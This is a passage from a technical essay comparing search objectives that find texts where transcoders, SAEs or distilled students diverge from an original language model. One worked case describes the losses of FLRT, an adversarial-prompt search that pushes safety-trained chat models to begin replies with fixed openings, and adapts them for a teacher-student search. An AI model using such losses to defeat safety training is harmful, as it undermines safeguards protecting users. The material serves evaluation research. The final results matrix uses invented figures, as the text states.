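The sparsest version, which had the same top token as the original at 86.4% of positions, averaged 0.1 active features per layer and token, or about three per token across all 28 layers. With ten active features per layer, the share of positions with a different top token fell from 13.6% to 9.2%. Without any transcoders, it was 28.5%. Retraining the MLP layers directly to match the original brought the share down to 8.5%, so the densest version was close to what this design could achieve with the available training data. None of these figures come from a search for text on which the models disagree.

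The researchers also tried replacing only the first k layers of the original, only the last k, or a single layer. The output KL was always lower than with every layer replaced, and it fell steadily as more of the original's layers were kept. They take this as evidence that each layer copies its own target instead of depending on later layers to correct its errors.

### Why the output may not follow

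The squared error weights all directions in activation space equally, but the network's output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose the output moves by 1 per unit of error in one direction and by 0.01 per unit in another. An error of length 1 in the first direction has a squared size of 1 and moves the output by 1. An error of length 10 in the second has a squared size of 100 but moves the output by only 0.1.

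A search that maximizes squared error would score the second text 100 times higher than the first. KL grows with the square of a small output change, so it would be about 100 times higher on the first text. The relative scores of the two texts therefore differ by a factor of about 10,000 between the two objectives.

The same point holds in general. Write e = ĥ − h for the error and J for the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. A small error changes the logits by roughly J · e. Putting this into the earlier approximation for KL gives

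KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ · Var(J · e)

where the variance is over next tokens, weighted by p. Two errors of the same length can therefore have very different effects, depending on how strongly J magnifies them. An error that raises every logit equally has no effect at all, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits.

A small error can also have a large effect, especially where the network makes a discrete choice. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many subnetworks ("experts") and runs only the few with the highest scores. According to *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (Yu, Wang and Chen, 2026), the choice stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring one rejected. If the gap is 0.02, the model would run a different expert if the first score fell by just over 0.01 and the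 second rose by the same amount. The derivative formula doesn't capture such a jump.

### Equal errors with different effects

Experiments on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, show how much the direction of an error matters. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, altered activations on about 2 million tokens of ordinary web text and measured the output KL. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Earlier researchers had reported the same result and took it as a sign that SAE errors were abnormally harmful.

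The comparison was partly at fault because a random point is equally likely to lie in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, subtracted one from another, and moved the original activation in the resulting direction. At layer 6, this changed the output about as much as the SAE's error did, but the match varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) describes the gap as disappearing with the new baseline, which slightly overstates these results.

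The simplest explanation is that changes in most random directions have little effect on GPT-2's output, which makes an SAE's errors look harmful by comparison. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that the model was more sensitive to changes towards activations it had produced than to changes in random directions. For a search, this means that the same squared error can change the output by different amounts, even within one layer of one model.

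The effect of an error isn't proportional to its size either. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened an error step by step, KL typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose. The pattern was most pronounced for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs generally have a large squared error but a low output KL. As their errors were lengthened, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then climbed sharply. For scale, two unrelated activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

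A search that maximized squared error would score end-to-end SAEs poorly on text where they work well. But on unusual text their errors could become large enough to affect the output, so an internal error that is harmless on one text may indicate that the SAE could fail on another.

### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

If the direction of an error matters this much, a surrogate can have lower reconstruction error than another and still match the model's predictions less closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a case of this when they compared transcoders with sparsified MLP layers. They sparsified each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B by keeping only its most active neurons and setting the rest to zero. Without further changes, this surrogate did poorly on both measures, with a high output KL and an FVU above 1. They think the normalization step after each MLP layer in Gemma 3 probably explains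 the high FVU.

They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. This brought the output KL below that of transcoders, but FVU remained substantially higher. Further corrections, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, reduced FVU without improving KL. They concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained to lower output KL as well as FVU. Some of their advantage on KL may therefore come from this training. The main result for choosing an objective still holds, since the two measures rank the finished surrogates in opposite orders on ordinary text.

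*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* found a similar split between two versions of one surrogate. The researchers normally trained the surrogate with a "bridging loss", which runs one model up to some layer, passes the activation to the other model for the remaining layers, and penalizes any change in the output. They trained the second version without this loss but kept the penalties on internal error and on the output KL of the full surrogate.

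That version's internal error remained very low. However, when its layers replaced only part of the original, the output KL was higher than with the bridging loss, most noticeably when they replaced the last few layers. Its activations were close to the original's by squared distance but less suitable as inputs to the other model's layers. An objective based on NMSE would not have detected this problem. Patched output KL is designed to detect it, although the version in the table tests only one direction, feeding the surrogate's activation into the original's later layers.

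Low error may not even show that a surrogate has captured anything the original learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found similar reconstruction scores in many settings. Low error on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found features the network uses.

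### Searches on internal activations

Thompson and colleagues applied their discrete search mainly to single neurons in Pythia-12B. The search requires an objective that is differentiable with respect to the tokens. Reconstruction error is differentiable almost everywhere, because an SAE or a transcoder is a short chain of differentiable steps.

One neuron in the study responded to words that introduce examples. The search showed that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it more strongly than either phrase alone. Scanning a dataset for the strongest activations did not find such combinations, which people rarely write. In general, the search also reached higher activations than the dataset did.

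A search for text with high reconstruction error would probably also combine several triggers in one short text. An SAE trained on ordinary text has rarely reconstructed activations like those this text produces, so a large error would be unsurprising. To judge whether the error matters, a researcher would need to know whether the output also changed and whether more natural text caused the same error.

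Li and colleagues searched for single-token changes or additions to a text that would change an SAE's features. They compared the most active features before and after each edit. In Gemma-2-9B, one edit typically left an overlap of only 20% to 30% between the two sets. In the most successful setting, the search could switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted. It failed to activate the features that were least active to begin with, perhaps because many of them never respond to any text.

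They also tried ordinary edits, in which another language model replaced one word with a synonym. Across five SAEs, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, and the individual features chosen for the test never switched on or off. The search showed that most of the features it targeted were unstable, which a test with synonyms alone would have missed.

To check whether the model's own activations had changed, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect one broad property in them, such as whether a request was harmful. After the edits, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The property was still detectable, but the activations could have changed in many other ways that the classifiers were not trained to detect. Some of the change in features may therefore reflect a real change in the activations.

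The experiment also compares two texts within one model, whereas a surrogate search compares two models on one text. It is relevant to objectives based on a chosen feature. If a single token can switch a feature off, a small error in the surrogate's activations might do the same, and a search would easily find such cases. The program should check how much the mismatch matters, for example by patching the surrogate's value of that feature into the original model.

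### What output divergence can miss

Internal error is most clearly useful for finding the source of a failure. Suppose a search on outputs finds a text with a KL divergence of 2 nats. Patching in the reconstruction of one layer at a time might give 0.01 nats for most layers but 1.5 for layer 9, which would make layer 9 the first place to look. If no single layer had much effect, the failure would probably come from errors that build up across layers or from an interaction between layers. Replacing the first k layers, for increasing k, would then show where the divergence starts to grow.

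Internal objectives can also find errors that later layers hide. Suppose the surrogate's third layer adds a wrong component and its sixth layer makes a second error that happens to remove it. The output is correct on that text, but on another text the second error may not occur, and the output would be wrong. A search on outputs would find no error on the first text, while a search on internal error would rank it highly. That text could then be the starting point for a second search on outputs.

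Output divergence is no use for the local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues, because it is always zero on the chosen prompt. The internal error, which is the size of the correction that the model adds back, can still be large.

Some evidence also suggests that a closer internal match can mean a better explanation. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of the model's MLP layers are active for any token, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors, which an ideal SAE or transcoder would recover. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time.

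The transcoder had a lower NMSE than the SAE (0.01 versus 0.038), and its features were closer to the true vectors. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its nearest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. But 0.709 is well short of 1, so even with an error of 1%, the transcoder identified many of the true vectors only roughly.

The test suits transcoders unusually well. The layer selects the eight largest values and adds up their vectors, almost exactly as a transcoder does, so a perfect copy is possible in principle. MLP layers in ordinary language models don't limit how many neurons can be active. Korznikov and colleagues also compared two methods rather than two texts, so their result doesn't establish that the features are most misleading on the text with the highest reconstruction error.

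Yu and colleagues give a different argument for internal matching, which concerns unfamiliar text. They replaced two consecutive blocks of Qwen3-1.7B with a learned linear map. Using the same number of updates for each, they trained one version of the map to reproduce the activation the missing blocks would have produced, and another to make the model predict the next token of the training text well. They repeated the comparison at three depths with three orderings of the training data.

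On held-out Wikipedia text, the version trained on next tokens predicted better in all nine comparisons, by an average of 0.19 nats per token, although its internal error was larger. On LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages, the version trained to match activations was better in all nine, by 0.07 to 0.20 nats depending on depth. The version trained on next tokens did worse on these passages than deleting the two blocks.

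These figures measure how well each model predicts text, not how closely it agrees with the original. On the Wikipedia text, the version with the larger internal error also had the larger output KL, but task performance didn't follow the same pattern. The maps learned from only 21 Wikipedia articles, which probably made it easy for the next-token version to overfit to their style. Still, a search deliberately moves away from familiar text, and in this experiment the surrogate that matched the original's activations handled that shift better.

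## Worked case: a student-teacher objective applied to a distilled model

A distilled student usually shares its teacher's vocabulary but not its layers. A search for text on which the two disagree needs a divergence, a rule for choosing the continuation, some limit on extreme tokens and a penalty on unreadable text. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) combines all four in a method called fluent student-teacher red-teaming. This method also compares two models, but it does so to test how well the safety training of chat models holds up against adversarial prompts.

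The search edits a prompt until the tested model imitates a modified copy of itself. It therefore minimizes a divergence, whereas a search for disagreement maximizes one. The losses (quantities a search minimizes) are still useful, because changing a loss's sign turns it into an objective to maximize.

### Three losses

Let y₁ … y_K be a fixed continuation. At position i, let gᵢ be the copy's next-token distribution and fᵢ the tested model's, each given the earlier tokens. The three losses are:

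Fixed opening: L₁ = −(1/F) · Σ ln fᵢ(yᵢ), over the first F tokens only

Cross-entropy: L₂ = −(1/K) · Σᵢ Σ gᵢ(v) · ln fᵢ(v), where the inner sum is over all tokens v

Activation distance: L₃ = (1/K) · Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖², where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations at one chosen layer

L₁ is low when the tested model is likely to begin its reply with a fixed opening. Suppose a user asks for a proof that there is a largest prime number, and the opening is "Here is the proof". If the model gives each of the four tokens a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02. The loss stays at 0.02 even if the model continues "that no largest prime exists", because L₁ covers only the opening. Thompson and Sklar found such reversals in models with strong safety training. The search also tended to place part of the opening in the prompt, which made the model more likely to repeat it without changing what came afterwards.

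The exact wording of the opening matters too, because a search for a less likely word is much harder, even if a more likely one would work. In one model, two ordinary opening words differed in probability by a factor of about 500 million.

L₂ also covers the later tokens, and it does not require exact wording. Suppose the copy gives "big" and "large" a probability of 0.5 each, and the fixed continuation contains "big". A tested model that also gives each word 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats, while one that gives "big" 0.98 and "large" 0.02 has 1.97 nats. If the loss counted only the probability of "big", as L₁ does, the second model would have a much lower loss than the first, 0.02 nats against 0.69.

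Cross-entropy equals the copy's entropy plus the KL divergence from the copy to the tested model. The copy's input excludes the edited part of the prompt, so its entropy is constant during the search, and lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL by the same amount. *FLRT* prints the formula with the two models in the opposite order, but its claim that cross-entropy and KL differ only by a constant holds only for the order used here.

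L₃ compares the models' activations at a chosen layer, before they produce any output. If the two models have identical weights above that layer, equal activations there guarantee equal predictions. If those weights differ, the models can make different predictions even when the distance is small.

Thompson and Sklar do not compare the three losses under equal conditions. Each reported run combines a fixed opening with one of the other two losses, so no run tests either of the other two alone. The runs that use activation distance also differ from those that use cross-entropy in the length of the opening, the weight on fluency and other settings. The argument against relying on a fixed opening is based on examples and a plausible mechanism, and the paper reports no measured advantage for either L₂ or L₃.

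### Turning the objective round

The rest of this worked case adapts these losses to a teacher and its distilled student. The adaptation is not a published result, and how well it works in a real search is an open question.

Both models receive the same harmless text x, such as the start of a recipe or a question about grammar. The teacher writes a continuation of K tokens, and both models then score it by teacher forcing. Let p be the teacher's next-token distribution, q the student's, and zᵢ the text plus the first i − 1 tokens of the continuation. The search maximizes

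J(x) = D(x) − λ · C(x) − μ · R(x), with D(x) = (1/K) · Σᵢ min( KL( p(· | zᵢ) ‖ q(· | zᵢ) ), c )

The constant c caps the contribution of any one token. C(x) is a fluency penalty averaged over several models, R(x) is a penalty on repetition, and λ and μ set their weights. The search loop that edits x can stay as it was. Several things change apart from the sign:

| | Red-teaming search | Adaptation |
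|---|---|---|
| Models compared | A chat model and its modified copy | A teacher and its distilled student |
| Which model sees the edited text | Only the tested model | Both |
| Continuation | Written once by the copy | Written by the teacher, and changes with the text |
| Goal | Small divergence | Large divergence |
| Limit on each token | A minimum loss | A maximum divergence |

Cross-entropy is no longer a safe substitute for KL, because both models see the edited text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the two are equivalent for training only when the teacher is fixed. Here every edit can change the teacher's distribution, and therefore its entropy. If both models spread their probability evenly over the same 100 tokens, the KL is zero but the cross-entropy is 4.61 nats. In the earlier example, where the original gives "yes" 0.90 and the surrogate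 gives it 0.999, the KL is 0.367 nats and the cross-entropy is 0.69. A search that maximized cross-entropy would therefore choose the text on which the models agree perfectly, and would drift towards text that is hard for any model to continue.

The fixed opening also becomes a weaker objective when it is reversed to look for text after which the teacher is likely to begin with a certain phrase and the student is not. The student might begin with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" and then give the same answer. *DeltaPrompts* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of divergence over whole replies, which a trivial difference in phrasing or one early token can dominate, so it compares only the final answers.

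Results on ordinary text give some support for letting the teacher write the continuation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compared the probabilities that a teacher and its distilled student gave to the same sentences. The gap was smallest on the student's own answers to test questions and larger on the teacher's answers. A student can therefore match its teacher closely on text it tends to write but assign the wrong probabilities to text that only the teacher would write. However, teacher-written text still does not show what the student does after its own mistakes.

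The more revealing direction of KL may also depend on the loss used to train the student. In a toy model of language, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that training with forward KL leaves the student's distribution more spread out than the teacher's. Training with reverse KL makes it narrower, until imitating the teacher becomes too difficult and the student's entropy suddenly rises. If real students behave similarly, one trained with forward KL would tend to add tokens that are improbable under the teacher, and a search using reverse KL is better suited to finding these. A student trained with reverse KL would more often lose tokens that the teacher would produce, which favours the forward KL used in D(x). Running the search in both directions is reasonable when the training loss is unknown.

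### What a cap changes

The red-teaming search sets a minimum of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, on each token's loss. This stops it from spending effort on tokens that already have a probability of at least 0.6. A token in the fixed opening with that probability is already the model's most likely token, so greedy decoding will choose it, and raising its probability to 0.99 would not change the text.

When we maximize divergence, the equivalent limit is a ceiling. Suppose the teacher writes 20 tokens after each of two texts. After the first text, the models diverge by 6 nats at one token and by 0.02 nats at each of the other 19. After the second, they diverge by 0.3 nats at every token.

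| Text | Mean with no cap | Mean with a cap of 2 nats | Mean with a cap of 0.51 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 6, the rest at 0.02 | 0.319 | 0.119 | 0.045 |
| Every token at 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The first text scores slightly higher than the second without a cap, but with a cap of 0.51 nats the second scores almost seven times as high as the first. Any cap below 5.62 nats reverses the order, so the reversal does not depend on choosing the cap carefully.

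The choice still matters for other comparisons, and 0.51 is probably too low for this purpose. Suppose the teacher is certain of one token. A student that gives that token a probability of 0.6 has a KL of 0.51 nats and still ranks it first, while a student that gives it 0.0001 has a KL of 9.2 nats and will almost never produce it. A cap of 0.51 gives both students the same score. When the teacher is certain of a token, the inequality of Deiseroth and colleagues implies that a top-1 flip requires a KL of at least 0.69 nats. With a cap of 2 nats, the score would keep rising until the student's probability for that token fell to about 0.14.

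Real pairs of models resemble the first text more than the second. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a student answer 1,000 maths problems four times each before distillation and scored 5.24 million token positions with both models. The two models' most likely tokens differed at 13.9% of positions. The fifth of positions with the highest reverse KL accounted for 94% of the total, so their average divergence was about 60 times that of the other positions. These measurements used reverse KL on student-written answers to ordinary problems, but they suggest that an uncapped mean would mostly reflect a few positions.

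Those positions are not necessarily the important ones. *DiffGate* (2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher on maths and coding problems. The largest gaps often fell on ordinary words or variable names rather than on the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. On maths, the average divergence was almost the same for the student's correct and incorrect solutions. A cap reduces the influence of trivial words, but neither the capped nor the uncapped mean would have identified the wrong solutions.

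A sensible cap is based on divergences measured on the pair before the search. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the divergence at every token of the student's answers to a sample of questions, then cap each token's divergence at a chosen percentile of those values. The same procedure would work with teacher-written continuations of ordinary text. After the search, the program should record the largest uncapped divergence in each text it returns, since a single extreme token may be the failure someone is looking for.

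### When the layers do not correspond

Activation distance is usually unavailable for a distilled pair. If the teacher's vectors have 4,096 entries and the student's have 2,048, the program cannot subtract one from the other. If the widths match but the teacher has 32 layers and the student has 16, subtraction is possible, but it is unclear which layers to compare. The student's eighth layer might match the teacher's sixteenth, or several of the teacher's layers combined.

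Even when the two models' vectors have the same size, the distance between them can be large without any disagreement, because two networks can compute the same function while storing their features in a different order. If one model represents some property as (3, 0) and the other as (0, 3), the squared distance is 18 although both vectors carry the same information. A search that maximized this distance would mostly find text on which that property is strongly present, whether or not the models disagree about it.

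Comparing the student's activations directly with the teacher's makes sense when the student began as a copy of the teacher and training changed it only moderately, or when training matched particular layers. In other cases, a researcher can train a linear map from the student's activations to the teacher's. The measured distance then includes the map's error, which is likely to grow on text unlike the text used to fit the map, and a search moves towards such text. Even where the layers correspond, a large difference in activations can have little effect on the output.

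Forward KL is the better default for distilled models because it needs only a shared vocabulary. If the vocabularies differ too, the two models have no common set of next tokens to compare, but one can still compare their answers, as Jung and colleagues do.

### Text that only a model finds fluent

A search can also raise J(x) by lowering the fluency penalty without making the text more readable. When Thompson and Sklar measured fluency with the tested model alone, the search found text that had high probability under that model but made no sense to a reader. One such string had a perplexity of 17.6. The search also repeated single tokens or short phrases dozens of times, because language models assign high probability to another repetition after a token has just appeared several times.

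The gain from repetition can be large. Suppose ordinary text has a cross-entropy of 3.5 nats per token. A 20-token text with ten unusual tokens at 4 nats each and ten repeated tokens at 0.1 nats each averages 2.05 nats. With λ = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.35 to 0.205, which improves the score by 0.145 without changing how much the two models disagree. That is about half of what the steady divergence contributed in the capping example.

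An experiment with people shows the same weakness in older models. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for sentences on which two language models disagreed. They started from natural eight-word sentences and replaced words one at a time, lowering the sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as high as the original's under the other. They used nine models, from tables of word pairs to GPT-2. They asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. People systematically chose the natural sentence over the altered one, even though one model assigned the altered sentence at least as high a probability. On these pairs, every model predicted people's choices worse than chance.

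One pair of altered sentences shows both the value and the limits of a second judge:

| Sentence | Log-probability, XLM | Log-probability, RoBERTa | Average | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The resilience is made stronger by early adversity." | −62.95 | −54.34 | −58.6 | 10 |
| "Every thing is made alive by infinite Ness." | −42.95 | −75.72 | −59.3 | 0 |

XLM by itself assigned the nonsense sentence about 500 million times the probability of the sensible one. Averaging the two models' scores puts the sensible sentence slightly ahead. Golan and colleagues chose this pair because the models disagreed about it, so adding a second model would not always correct the first this well. The pair does show that one badly mistaken model can almost outweigh another that is right. Scoring each sentence by its lower log-probability would separate the two more clearly, at −62.95 against −75.72,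 but the search would then avoid any text that even one model scores as improbable.

Thompson and Sklar average the fluency penalty over two or three models, on the grounds that a search is much less likely to find nonsense that all of them rate as probable. They also add a repetition penalty. For a text of n tokens it has the form

R(x) = (1/n) · Σ (n_v − 1)^1.5, over the distinct tokens v in the text

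where n_v is the number of times token v occurs. A token that occurs once adds nothing to the sum, one that occurs twice adds 1, five times adds 8, and ten times adds 27. The rising cost is meant to offset the growing ease of each repetition. The formula treats five uses of "the" as harshly as five uses of a nonsense word, and the paper suggests that correcting for how common each token normally is might help.

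Text can also be locally fluent but incoherent as a whole. When Thompson and Sklar started from long random strings, the results contained plausible stretches of different languages. Average cross-entropy does little to prevent this, because most tokens fit their neighbours. Starting from existing text, or from almost nothing, avoided the problem. An ordinary sentence is already the natural starting point for testing a distilled student.

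The models used to score fluency should be independent of the pair under test. The red-teaming search included the tested model in its fluency average, which would distort a search for disagreement. Suppose the student's cross-entropy on old legal documents is 3 nats per token higher than that of other models. With λ = 0.1 and the student as the only model scoring fluency, the extra cross-entropy would lower such a document's score by 0.3, enough to cancel the steady divergence in the capping example. The search would then avoid the text that the student handles worst.

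The teacher is a poor measure of fluency for a different reason. It may assign high probability to some nonsense, which the search would then count as fluent. Adding the student, or another student of the same teacher, as a second measure would help less than adding an unrelated model, because a model trained on the teacher's outputs probably shares some of its errors.

Thompson and colleagues point out that a gradient-guided search can use a different model to judge fluency only if that model divides text into the same tokens. They also found that larger judges produced more readable results. A search that needs only scores, not gradients, can store the text as ordinary characters and let each model tokenize it separately. This also rules out token sequences that no typed text would produce. A disagreement on such a sequence could disappear when someone copied the text and ran it again.

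### Published searches for teacher-student gaps

Several recent projects look for inputs that separate a teacher from its student. Most aim to find better training material, so they measure success by how much the student improves, not by how serious its failures were. *TabKD* (2026) applies the idea to tabular data, training a generator to produce rows that maximize the KL divergence between teacher and student. For chat models, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cycle in which the student imitates a proprietary model, which then identifies "hard samples" on which the student's answers still fall short and writes new ones of the same kind. The cycle repeats because hard samples become easy for the student after training.

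Jung and colleagues measured how often two models' answers to ordinary prompts differ. They used the 235-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which answer questions about images. They sampled 16 replies to each question from each model, used a third model to group equivalent answers, and computed the reverse KL between the two sets of answers. Of 139,000 questions about charts and documents, up to 69% had a divergence of zero.

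Zero here means that no difference appeared in 16 replies. An answer that one model gives 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples, so the models may still have rarer disagreements on some of those questions. Small samples can also make KL infinite, because the student may give an answer that the teacher never gave in its 16 replies. To avoid this, a search would need to smooth the counts or use total variation instead.

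Jung and colleagues had the teacher write more questions that would separate it from the student. When the teacher was given only existing questions as examples, 44% of its new questions separated the models, compared with 31% of the existing ones. The teacher then compared pairs of replies that reached different answers, named the skill that the student lacked, such as reading values off a logarithmic scale, and wrote questions that required such skills. The share rose to 57%. This search is guided by descriptions of past failures instead of gradients, and it produces readable questions without a fluency penalty.

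They also tested whether the gaps mattered for training. With 500 training questions of any kind, the student improved by about 1%. Adding more questions with zero divergence soon stopped helping, even at 20 times the number, but adding more with some divergence kept improving the student. Differences in final answers therefore indicated something the student could still learn, at least for this pair and these tasks.

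The closest published relative of the adaptation is the method of Sun and colleagues. They train a question generator, which starts as a copy of the student, against a frozen teacher and student. For each question, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores the same tokens. The generator's reward at position i is

sᵢ = min( δᵢ / δ_ref, 1 ) · ωᵢ

Here δᵢ is the KL from teacher to student over the tokens that either model ranks near the top, and δ_ref is the percentile used as a cap. The weight ωᵢ is the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's top candidates. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) introduced this weight to separate corrections that the student can readily absorb from disagreements outside those candidates.

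That weight suits training but would be a mistake in a test of the student. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.95 to a token that is not among the student's leading candidates. Then ωᵢ is at most 0.05, and so is the reward, however large the KL. If the teacher's most likely token is instead the student's second most likely, ωᵢ can be close to 1 and the reward up to 20 times higher. The first case is the worse failure, because the student has almost no chance of producing the teacher's token. A search for failures should leave the weight out, as D(x) does.

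A generator could also collect reward by repeating one successful question or by asking for long answers. Sun and colleagues therefore group similar questions within each batch and reduce the reward for questions in large groups and for long answers. When Jung and colleagues kept only the existing questions with a gap, the diversity of the set fell by up to 29%. The earlier *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models by picking questions one at a time from a large pool. It picks the question on which two models' replies are least alike, with a penalty for resembling questions already picked. The adaptation could use a similar penalty by running the search repeatedly and lowering the score of text that resembles earlier results.

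Sun and colleagues report that their generated questions produced 28% more total signal than a standard set of maths problems, from student answers that were 20% shorter, which is about 1.6 times as much signal per token. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 25.7% on six maths benchmarks before distillation, and its teacher averaged 48.4%. Distillation on the generated questions raised the student's average to 46.2%, compared with 44.1% for real questions selected for high KL and 41.1% for questions from the untrained generator.

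These results suggest that a program can learn to produce text on which a teacher and a student differ, and that the differences are often worth correcting. The students tested, however, had not yet been distilled from that teacher. A distilled student should differ from its teacher less often and by smaller amounts, and a generator that starts as a copy of the student may seldom write the unfamiliar kinds of text on which they still differ. Editing tokens directly avoids that limitation, but it requires fluency controls that a generator mostly does not need.

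## How the objective changes which failures are found

A surrogate can fail in several ways, and a search returns only the highest-scoring texts, so the objective determines which failures are found. In a lost alternative (case B of the earlier three-case example), the surrogate almost never produces a token that the original sometimes does. In a confident reversal (case C), a different token is clearly the most likely under each model. At a near-tie (case A), the original's top two tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change is enough to swap them. In delayed drift, the two models' replies start out alike and diverge later. The surrogate can also make an internal error that has no effect on its output.

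| Objective | Failure it favours | Typical false alarm | Cost per candidate | Surrogates it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, next token | Lost alternatives | One unimportant token, such as a rare spelling | One pass through each model | Any with the original's vocabulary |
| Reverse KL, next token | Tokens that the surrogate adds | The same | The same | The same |
| Total variation, next token | Large shifts of probability | Probability that moves between synonyms | The same | The same |
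| Raw top-1 flip | Any flip, most easily at near-ties | Rounding | The same | The same |
| Margin score D | Confident reversals | Two wordings of one reply | The same | The same |
| KL over a continuation | Delayed drift | Long replies and sampling noise | One or more generated replies, which the other model then reads | The same |
| Divergence between final answers | Changed conclusions | Answers missing from a small sample by chance | Many replies from each model (16 for Jung and colleagues), plus grouping | Any, even with another vocabulary |
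| Reconstruction error | Internal errors of any kind | Errors without output effect | Part of a pass through the original, plus the SAE or transcoder | Those whose activations match the original's one to one |
| Patched output KL | Internal errors that change the prediction | Errors that the surrogate's own later layers would correct | A full pass, plus a second one through the later layers | The same |

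Most of these entries follow from the formulas or from tests on ordinary text, so they are predictions about what a search would find. Some rows may overlap more than they appear to in the table. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) let a teacher model intervene in a student's answers where the two diverged most. With Jensen-Shannon divergence as the measure, intervening at 9.2% of positions raised accuracy to 60.3%, close to the teacher's 60.6%. Forward and reverse KL did about as well. Choosing positions by the student's entropy gave 50.0%, and choosing them by the teacher's entropy gave 37.2%.

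The exact formula therefore seems to matter less for locating the positions that affect an answer than whether the score compares the two models at all. However, these positions came from ordinary answers. The formula may matter more in a search, which pushes the score towards extreme values, where the formulas differ most.

A search of preprints found no study that runs the same discrete search under all four families of objective on one surrogate, although work published elsewhere may exist. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for text on which two numerical precisions of one language model disagree, but they use a single joint objective.

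### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would run the same search loop once for each objective, with the same two models and starting texts. The surrogate would have to be a quantized copy or a replacement model, because a distilled student usually has no activations that match the teacher's.

Using the same fluency weight λ for every objective would make the comparison unfair. Total variation can't exceed 1, so with λ = 0.1 a rise of 10 nats in a text's cross-entropy cancels the largest possible gain. KL has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the same penalty. A fixed ceiling on cross-entropy is better. The program rejects any candidate above, say, 5 nats per token, whichever objective it is using.

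The compute should be equal too, which puts objectives that need more of it per candidate at a severe disadvantage. The search loop described earlier scores 76,800 candidates of 12 tokens each. If it compares the models only at the last position, the two models together read 24 tokens per candidate, or 1.84 million in all. If it uses ten continuations of 50 tokens, each candidate takes 1,024 tokens, because the original reads 12 and writes 500, and the surrogate reads the same 512. The same 1.84 million tokens then cover only 1,800 candidates, or about seven rounds instead of 300. A second comparison with equal numbers of candidates would separate the quality of an objective from the compute it needs.

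The program should save both models' full next-token distributions for every text it returns, so that researchers can calculate new scores later. For a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, *Displacement Is Not Direction* puts the size of one full distribution at about 485 kilobytes, compared with 480 bytes for the 60 most likely tokens. Saving the full distributions for a thousand texts with 50 positions each would take about 24 gigabytes per model. This is worth the space because the shorter record omits the surrogate's probabilities for the very tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero in the surrogate.

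Human judgments or task results must then determine which disagreements matter. Human judges should see both replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one or which search found the text. Golan and colleagues had people choose between two sentences instead of rating each one, because ratings shift with whatever the person has just read. They also measured how well people's choices predicted one another's, which gives a realistic upper limit on how well any model can predict those choices.

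Their results depended heavily on how they obtained the sentence pairs. On random pairs of natural sentences, all nine language models did about equally well at predicting people's choices. Six models fell significantly below the human limit on natural pairs selected for disagreement, and eight did on pairs that a search had edited.

### Reading the matrix

Every text a search returns gets a score under every objective. The objectives have different units, so it helps to convert each score to a percentile of the scores that ordinary text gets under the same objective. The table below illustrates the result with invented figures. Each row gives the median percentiles for the texts from one search.

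| Objective of the search | Next-token KL | Margin score | Continuation KL | Internal error | Real failures, by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token KL | 99.9 | 82 | 98 | 90 | 30% |
| Margin score | 97 | 99.9 | 96 | 74 | 35% |
| Continuation KL | 93 | 85 | 95 | 80 | 40% |
| Internal error | 61 | 52 | 58 | 99.9 | 5% |
| None (ordinary text) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2% |

Each row shows whether texts that are extreme on one measure also score badly on the others. The texts with high internal error score close to ordinary texts on every other measure, and the judges confirm few of them, so most of these internal errors don't affect the output.

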